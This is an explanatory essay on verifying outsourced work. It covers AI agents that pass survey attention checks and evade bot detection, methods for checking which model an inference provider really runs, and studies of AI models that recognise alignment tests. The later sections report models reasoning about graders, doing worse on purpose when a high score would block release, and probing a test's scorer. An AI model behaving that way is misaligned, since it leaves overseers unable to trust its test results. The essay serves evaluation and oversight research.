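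A language model can read every question at almost no cost. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers surveys as an invented person with a given age, income and education, and keeps its earlier answers in memory. It passed almost all of 6,000 standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, the program's main version always typed 17.

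Westwood also tried what researchers call reverse shibboleths, questions meant to catch a machine that answers too well. Asked for US state capitals, the program got nearly all of them right when playing someone with a postgraduate degree, but fewer than a third when playing someone who had not finished high school.

The program did not need to tell attention checks from ordinary questions, because it could pass every check. A correct answer to a check shows that something has read the question, but the researcher wants to know what a person thinks, and an opinion can't be checked against a correct answer. In labeling work the same program might do no harm, since a correct label is useful whether a person or a program supplies it.

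Westwood showed that such a program was possible, but not how many were taking surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents, 211 people who took the survey in person, and samples from seven online platforms. Some tests were useless because agents passed them as easily as people did, and others because many people failed them. The five that worked well checked typing rhythm, whether answers were suspiciously good, whether the respondent obeyed instructions in invisible text (in two versions), and the score from reCAPTCHA, a tool that websites use to detect bots.

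About 2% of the people tested in person failed at least one of the five. Online, the rate ranged from 6% on the platform Prolific, not significantly more than in person, to about 40% in a sample from MTurk. Some of the failures may not have been AI agents, since a person who looks up an answer and pastes it in may also fail. The full MTurk sample was significantly more tolerant of using AI to fill in surveys than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed.

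Other researchers think the danger is exaggerated. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued in a letter that Westwood and others had overstated their case and conflated separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the letter. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer was "not yet". Both the letter and the study have authors who work for Prolific or have advised it. Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific supports these critics, but their figure for MTurk does not.

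People who use AI to help with their own answers are harder to count. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove they used AI, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use it.

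The tests worked best against designers who didn't know them. Zhang and colleagues asked outside experts to build agents that could evade detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey's contents. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every test and could practice on the survey. He did not try to evade reCAPTCHA, because that would have broken the terms of use.

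The seventh agent took nearly three times as long as a person and cost about $6 to run for a survey that paid $1. No lazy worker would use it at that cost, but someone who wants to distort a poll might, and the cost could fall as models get cheaper. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests and keep developing new ones, so that nobody can build an agent in advance to pass them.

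## Rented AI inference: checking which model a provider ran

Renting a large language model is a modern form of outsourced computing. A customer pays for answers from a named model, and a provider generates them on its own machines. The provider is the worker, and it can save money by running something cheaper than it advertises. It may substitute a smaller model or quantize the right one, which means storing each of the model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists other savings, such as skipping some of the model's layers or reusing a stored answer to a similar question.

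Honest providers make mistakes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely words, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a customer can't check which model a provider ran by running a copy and looking for identical text. A model builds its answer from tokens (words or pieces of words) and normally picks each one at random, favoring the more likely ones. Even without this randomness, rounding differences can change a token, and every later token depends on it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) set several services to always pick the most likely token. Over 100 prompts, the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers'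 own copies of the models.

### Comparing answers from outside

A customer can still test whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) by having the model continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts. They collected an average of ten answers per extract from the provider and the same number from a trusted copy, and cut each answer to 50 tokens.

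They measured the similarity of two answers by the number of positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is then

average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the provider's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If answers from the same source agree at 20 positions on average and answers from different sources at only 16, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 16) = 8. The distance should be close to zero if both sets come from the same model. To measure how much it varies by chance, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets from the trusted copy and calculated the distance between them. They flagged a provider only if its distance was in the top 5% of these values.

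In simulations, the test caught compressed or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Gao and colleagues then tried it, with a stricter limit of 1%, on 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. Some of these 11 were as far from Meta's published model as a completely different model would be.

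A flag shows that the output differs, but not why. The provider may have compressed the model or set up the software incorrectly. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, though it was one of only two providers that disclosed changes likely to affect the output. The researchers did not share their results with the company before publication.

### Providers who substitute sometimes

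A provider can greatly weaken the test by cheating on only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit versions of two large Llama models with genuine ones. When an 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would flag an honest provider.

The formula gives a squared distance, so if the provider replaces only a share ρ of its answers, the distance falls to ρ² times its value under full substitution. Replacing 20% leaves 4% of the signal, and the customer needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it, or 6,250 instead of 250. A large customer can still afford that, and the provider saves at most a fifth of its costs. If the provider replaces only 1%, the customer would need roughly 10,000 times as many answers as for full substitution.

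Even when there was no mixing, Cai and colleagues detected 8-bit compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, a far lower rate than Gao and colleagues' results would suggest.

A provider can also try to detect audits. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends matches to the genuine model and answers everything else with a cheap one. Asking "What model are you?" is especially easy to defeat, and even genuine models could usually give only their family and developer, not their size or compression. Gao and colleagues' test would also be easy to spot if a customer sent the same 25 prompts ten times each from one account.

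As with worn-out gold questions, each audit prompt that the provider recognizes lowers the effective check rate.

*KBF* (2026) therefore proposes cheap questions that look like ordinary requests and can be replaced with new ones. They lie near the edge of the genuine model's knowledge, where it still answers consistently but a cheaper model often gives a different answer. The method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and wrongly flagged none of 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 17%.

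Fresh questions don't help against every provider. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) also considers a provider that imitates the genuine model's pattern of answers to short questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) focuses on providers that send only some requests to a different model, and tries to estimate what share they divert.

Honest providers run the same model in different ways, which can also cause false alarms. Many add hidden instructions to each request, and *AgentProv* (2026) found that these can make text-based tests accuse them of substitution. *AgentProv* instead checks which software tools the model selects in a given situation. *API-TAIL* (2026) requires a false alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest service it evaluates, not just on average.

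A clean result covers only the requests in the audit. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that some resold versions of GPT models differed from the official ones, but it warns against treating a pass as proof that a provider serves the model it claims to. All these outside tests work only if the provider doesn't recognize them.

### Fingerprints of the computation

A cooperating provider can supply much better evidence. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token. If the provider kept the activations, a checker with its own copy of the model could recompute and compare them, but they take up a lot of space. For 32 tokens from a small Llama model, the last layer alone produces 262 kilobytes.

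Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, reduce this to a fingerprint of 258 bytes. The method works as follows:

1. For every 32 tokens, the provider picks out the 128 largest activations in the last layer.
2. It finds a polynomial that gives the right value at each of the 128 positions and stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients. This takes a third of the space of storing every position and value.
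3. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest activations and uses the polynomial to look up the provider's values at those positions.
4. It compares the two sets of values and accepts the answer if they are close enough.

Large activations are useful because rounding affects them least. A small one may be the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either can change it greatly. The small differences that remain in large activations would still change an ordinary hash.

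A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. The checker allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ. Where the exponents agree, the digits must be close on average. The tests left a wide margin:

| What the provider ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model and prompt, on various hardware and software | at most 28 |
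| The right model with hidden extra instructions | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms or missed cheats, but they chose the limits after analyzing the errors, so the gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence than the perfect score. The margin was small for 8-bit compression, and they think the method may detect such compression reliably only when provider and checker use the same hardware and software.

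For a model with 13 billion parameters, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds. Checking is faster than generating because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put checking at three to five times as many tokens per second as generating.

This speed also helps a cheat. A provider can write the answer with a small model, then run the finished text through the large one to get valid fingerprints, which show that the large model processed the text but not that it wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that fingerprints remove the main incentive to cheat, because the provider still has to run the right model. But by their figures, reading text costs a fifth to a third as much as writing it. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, the provider still saves more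 than half the cost of writing the answer with the large model.

### Training on strangers' machines

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect, the company behind TOPLOC, used the method to train a 32-billion-parameter model on computers that anyone could contribute. The contributors' machines tried to solve mathematics and programming problems with the current version of the model, and Prime Intellect's own machines used the attempts to improve it. The contributors' machines did about four fifths of the computing.

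Each machine uploaded its attempts with their fingerprints, which committed it to those results. Trusted checkers then recomputed a random selection, usually within a minute. If a file failed the check, its owner paid a penalty and was removed from the project. Making the fingerprints slowed the machines by only about 1%.

Jaghouar and colleagues added checks for other ways to save work:

- Contributors could have picked easy problems, so a fixed formula chose the problems from the machine's address, the training step and the number of files already submitted.
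- Long answers cost more to produce. Each answer therefore had to reach the maximum length or stop at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%. An honest machine can occasionally fail this test by chance.
- To catch text from a small model, the checkers looked at how likely the large model thought each token was. Its own tokens mostly have probabilities near 1, while a small model's text also contains many with probabilities near 0.

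The run shows that fingerprints add little enough overhead for a real project with untrusted workers to use them. Jaghouar and colleagues don't report how many cheats the checks caught, so the run is weaker evidence of how well fingerprints deter cheating.

### Sharing the random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues found a more direct way to check which model wrote the text. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. Widely used software such as vLLM adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker start their random number generators from the same seed, they add the same noise. In tests, they then picked the same token more than 98% of the time.

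When they disagree, the checker measures the gap:

gap = (score + T × noise) for the checker's token − (score + T × noise) for the provider's token,

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the checker's token has a total of 12.41 and the provider's has 12.40, rounding probably explains the difference. If the provider's has only 9, something else is wrong. The checker limits the size of any one gap and averages over many tokens.

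This method, Token-DiFR, distinguished 4-bit compression from honest computation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Milder changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 for 8-bit compression of the model's working memory.

The checker can judge each long answer separately, so mixing in genuine answers no longer weakens the evidence of substitution. If the provider falsifies 20% of 1,000 answers and the checker tests 1%, the formula from the first section gives an 86% chance of testing at least one false answer. But if each test has a 1% false alarm rate, an honest provider has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of the ten tests. The checker should therefore test more answers before accusing anyone.

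On current evidence, Token-DiFR is the leading method for models whose weights are public. It requires no extra computation from the provider, and the checker runs the model once over each sampled answer. The provider must let the customer set the seed, unless the customer sets the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from sampling.

For short answers, the same paper proposes a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR, which compresses the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix. It needed only two tokens to detect that a model had been compressed to 4 bits, and it used 25% to 75% less data than existing methods. In one difficult comparison, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32 for the same accuracy. But these comparisons come from the method's inventors, and TOPLOC has already worked in a large training run.

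Both methods require recomputation, so the checker needs the model's weights and suitable hardware, preferably matching the provider's. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from several kinds of GPU as honest, their standard score for one model could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Averaging differently solved this. They also found that honest results from one popular program differed from the reference about as much as results produced with 8-bit compression of working memory. The customer has to decide whether to accept such a difference.

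### Two providers and a referee

A customer who can't run the model at all can hire two providers and settle any disagreement with a dispute game like Truebit's, in which a referee recomputes only the first step where the providers' results differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this game to machine learning, where a program's state may fill many gigabytes and a single training step is too large for a referee with little computing power.

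The search has two phases. Suppose two providers train the same model for 8,000 steps and get different results. Each sends the referee hashes of the model at 20 evenly spaced points. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the providers rerun only the 400 steps before it and send 20 more hashes. One more round narrows the dispute to a single training step, by which point the providers have repeated about 5% of the work.

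In the second phase, the referee divides that step into operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Each provider sends a hash of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee again looks for the first difference. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the customer's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, it traces the input back to a value they both accepted. It runs the operation itself only if they agree on the inputs but not on the output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The same method works for inference.

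The referee compares hashes, so honest providers must produce exactly the same bits. Otherwise, two honest providers with different GPUs would disagree at the first rounding difference, and the referee would rule against whichever one didn't match the referee's own result. *EigenAI* (2026), which also settles disputes by recomputation, requires bit-identical results for the same reason.

BOINC avoids such disagreements by sending copies of a task to similar machines. Arun and colleagues instead make different machines do the arithmetic in the same order. Each number in a matrix product is a sum of many terms. Their software, RepOps, lets a GPU work on different sums at the same time but adds the terms within each sum in a fixed order.

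RepOps leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused. Inference with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters took 98% longer, so running it on two providers takes about four times as much computing as one ordinary run. A smaller Llama model took 58% longer on a powerful GPU and 218% longer on a weak one. RepOps also supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per provider, while providers commonly use 16-bit numbers and spread large models over several GPUs.

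Repeatable inference on identical hardware has since become easier. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the most likely token. The experimenters removed most of this variation by keeping the order of the arithmetic the same however many requests the server was handling. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two popular inference programs, have adopted this approach. The *LLM-42* system instead generates tokens at normal speed, then recomputes them in a fixed order before releasing them and goes back if any differ. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a paper whose title describes bit-exact verification "without performance tradeoffs", so the slowdown may shrink further.

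Even with exact arithmetic, Arun and colleagues guarantee the right result only if at least one provider is honest. They leave open how to pay providers in a way that discourages collusion, which is the problem that bounties and informers' contracts were meant to solve.

### Checking without a copy of the model

An outside checker can't recompute answers from a model whose weights are secret. One alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can certify which program and weights it is running. When Cai and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model, the protected system produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at once and 15% fewer with a single request. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to offer the service.

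A mathematical proof would remove the need for that trust, but it still takes far too much computation for everyday use. *FlashProve-Next* aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor and that would cover the model exactly as the provider runs it. Earlier systems typically require a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only part of the computation. The provider divides it into chunks, commits to all of them, and then proves a random sample. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, one inference took 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the whole-number version of the model. Committing to 163 chunks and proving five of them took 21 minutes, and an ordinary processor checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. But a provider that falsified just one of the 163 chunks would go undetected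 97% of the time.

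## Known-answer tests of AI models that can tell a test from real use

A customer who knows which model a provider runs still has to find out how that model behaves. Developers and outside evaluators test a model before its release, and developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. In these tests, the model is the worker, and the supervisor uses its test answers to predict its answers in real use.

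Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can solve a mathematics problem, while alignment tests measure what it does when it has a choice. For example, an alignment test might have a model keep safety records, show it a reading above the permitted limit, and give it the chance to falsify the log. The known answer is the action that the supervisor decided on in advance.

### The model as worker

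The parts of the older schemes have rough counterparts in the testing of models:

| Volunteer or crowd work | AI model |
|---|---|
| Task | A request, or a longer job with software tools |
| Known-answer check | A test with a correct answer or action fixed in advance |
| Fine | A penalty in training, or a delayed release |
| Blacklisting | Withdrawal of the model |
| Return under a new name | Release of a new version |

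Unlike a fine, which changes only a human worker's incentives, a training penalty changes the model itself by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The supervisor needs no deposit and doesn't have to know what the model gains by misbehaving. But the supervisor can penalize only detected behavior. If a model responds differently to tests and to real requests, training on tests may improve little besides its test results.

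Developers sometimes withdraw a model. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model after several incidents during long jobs, and then rebuilt its safeguards.

A supervisor can test a model far more thoroughly than it can test a volunteer, because the same weights handle every task. A volunteer might complete 300 tasks, while a developer can run 300,000 tests before release. If the model passes all N independent tests, the supervisor can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 3/N, since a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. This limit is 1% after 300 tests and 0.001% after 300,000. It applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way on real tasks as on tests.

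A failure by one copy of the model also counts against every other copy. If the supervisor stops all the copies at the first failure, Sarmenta's constant number of accepted errors per saboteur applies once to the whole model, however many copies are running. But the copies work at the same time, so thousands of other results may go out before anyone examines the one that failed.

A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so a supervisor can give it the same test a thousand times to see how often it fails. Sarmenta's volunteers, by contrast, could recognize a repeated check by keeping a list. The supervisor can also change one detail of the test and compare the results, which is hard to do with a person who remembers the first attempt.

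These advantages are limited because an update changes the weights, which makes the old record only a rough guide to the new version. Behavior can also shift between updates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its models may partly explain this.

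Older problems return when models can remember and communicate. Many agents, models that carry out long jobs with software tools, keep notes between sessions or search the web, where they may find a test they will later face. Agents that exchange messages can pool what they learn, as crowd workers do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents in a July security test had acted mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

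### How well models recognize tests

Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine models which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks.

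In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, for example whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone. A question that works well with one model may work badly with another, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest.

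Such measurements partly reflect writing style. Li and colleagues found that every model they used as a judge rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those with other models. The identity of the model that wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it should explain none. Their scores are also meant as an upper limit, because they asked about tests directly, whereas a model working on a task may never consider the question.

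Williams and colleagues found a much sharper division between tests and real use in OpenAI's own data. They showed GPT-5.2 its own finished transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests in each of six groups of conventional tests, but only 5.38% of 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations. The false alarms came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. If a model acted on judgments this accurate, the recognition formula for gold questions would put the effective check rate at little more than 1% of the actual rate.

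Researchers can also measure how often a model recognizes a test by reading the reasoning it writes before its answer. In September 2025, a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like an alignment test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced these remarks to a stretch of o3's training that rewarded it for solving problems. During that stretch, the share of alignment tests on which the model wrote such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

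Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor its work. Metagaming became more common on both kinds of test. In the test with the falsified log, it rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

How often models mention a test depends heavily on the test. Williams and colleagues found such remarks in 26.8% of GPT-5.2's transcripts from tests for scheming (secretly pursuing goals of its own), 1.2% of those from tests for cheating on assigned tasks, and 0.018% of those from real conversations. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026),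 which studied whether models exploit loopholes in their instructions, calls the rate in its tests extremely low.

Rates of test awareness can also change quickly from one generation of models to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), the finding came from Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same month, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model said it was aware of being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

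A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than Opus 4.5 but could often tell them from real use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau looked for this unstated recognition in the activations of six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They averaged the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator.

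That difference separated benchmark questions from real requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to 1,000 questions from an honesty test showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal also poorly predicted which responses would mention a test. Real requests and benchmark questions differ in style as well as purpose, so the signal may partly reflect style. But strengthening the signal made three of four models write about being tested more often.

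### Whether recognition changes behavior

Recognition makes a test misleading only if the model acts on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, writing about it and acting on the recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Nayan and colleagues in which recognizing a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it varied independently.

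The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the task the same and change only how the model represents the situation. Anthropic found several patterns in Opus 4.6's activations that were associated with tests, and damped them one at a time. Damping one pattern moderately increased misaligned behavior, according to a passage from the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Damping the others, or random patterns used for comparison, had much less effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some scenarios. The tests probably made both models look somewhat safer than they were.

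A simpler experiment is to tell the model it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task they could complete by a forbidden shortcut. Adding an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one deliberately tempting task, and peralice calls it tentative.

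Telling a model that someone may be watching can have a similar effect. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten older models had to choose between following a rule and expressing a value such as sympathy. They followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

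Several other experiments found little or no effect. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open models, or removed them, and the answers changed very little, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two conditions. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the effects of test awareness and of reasoning about grading as modest but worth watching.

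Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved on a test with how they behaved in similar situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether an agent respected warnings it met during a job, and the real cases came from logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

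The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their success seems to have depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warning, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that they should resist malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

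Those two figures alone don't show the cause, since a model might misread both the warning and the test when a case is confusing. But Hsu and Arnesen also varied the instructions. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, while telling them the right purpose raised their success substantially and telling them the wrong one lowered it substantially. The real cases only roughly matched the test, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

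Adding "this is a test" to a prompt is therefore not enough to measure the effect of recognition. The line made a large difference for Fable 5.2, where it also gave the test's purpose, but none for OpenAI's models until Hsu and Arnesen told them the purpose. To correct a test score, a supervisor has to know which behavior the model predicts will score well.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, finds this information missing from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, an examination of the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. But cheema argues that the card barely estimates whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. A reader knows that the test results need a correction but not in which direction.

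Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions from such tests. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on extreme scenarios that included blackmail and attempted murder (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often written that it was in a test, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behavior in a real emergency. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned tests so often. According to the passage Ivanov quotes, Apollo Research thought it could learn little about a Claude model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

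Training a model not to mention tests could make matters worse, because it might learn to recognize them without saying so in its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that during o3's later training, metagaming in the test with the falsified log fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or still reasoned about the grader without writing it down.

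In a different test, the model learned that a high score would block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same later training, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### Wrong and leaked answer keys

A capability test can mislead even if the model doesn't distinguish tests from real use, because the answer key may be wrong or the model may have seen it. In 2026 OpenAI audited two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The first contains 500 problems from real software projects, and hidden tests check whether the model has fixed each one.

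OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of the 500 in the SWE-bench Verified coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if all the problems outside the audit were sound. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

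Together, the two faults mean that a model that works out its own correct repair may fail a faulty test, while a model that has memorized the original repair passes. Gold questions have the same weakness when workers share the answers, but a model can learn the answers without intending to cheat if they were in its training data.

In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, corrected FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the correction addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. A wrong answer key makes good models look weak, just as it would get honest workers banned in Sarmenta's scheme. It also hides progress, because if a tenth of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores only 90%. A model that scores much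 higher has probably seen the key.

A leak doesn't always inflate a score by much. Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after an improved filter found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. For a single agent, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a group of agents, it blocked the leaks and reran the 11 affected problems, and the agents still solved eight.

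### Fresh questions

New questions are the simplest remedy for leaked answers. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) gives the example of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place in March, after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Opus 4.8 scored 96.7, compared with 69.3 for the previous version.

Fresh questions can still look like tests. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 recognized 99.93% of its transcripts from AIME, a similar mathematics contest, as tests. This may not matter for a capability test, since the model still has to solve the problems. It matters if the model has a reason to do badly, or if the supervisor wants to know how it behaves outside tests.

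### Tests drawn from real use

To make tests that models can't easily recognize, Williams and colleagues start with real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. The developer draws a random sample of conversations with the current model, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and an audit looks for new ones.
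4. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, so that the developer can compare the forecast with what happened.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. By the recognition formula, the effective check rate is therefore no lower than the real one. Like secret duplicates, the simulated conversations have no answer key, so the result depends on how well the graders judge.

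Williams and colleagues tested the forecasts on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7.

Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each type of misbehavior would stay as common as it was with the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest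 error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A more basic limitation is that simulations can miss rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 90% chance of missing it. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with tools or uses that didn't exist at the time. These cases still require conventional tests, because the supervisor can create the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it.

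Agents are harder to simulate than chat models because each step depends on files and services that may have changed. An unreleased agent also can't safely repeat its work on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a third model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first. After the imitating model got access to the original run, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

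This realism may not last. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring of real use and adversarial audits, and discusses the effect of test awareness. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that newer models notice inconsistencies more easily, so a simulation that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even tests built from real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

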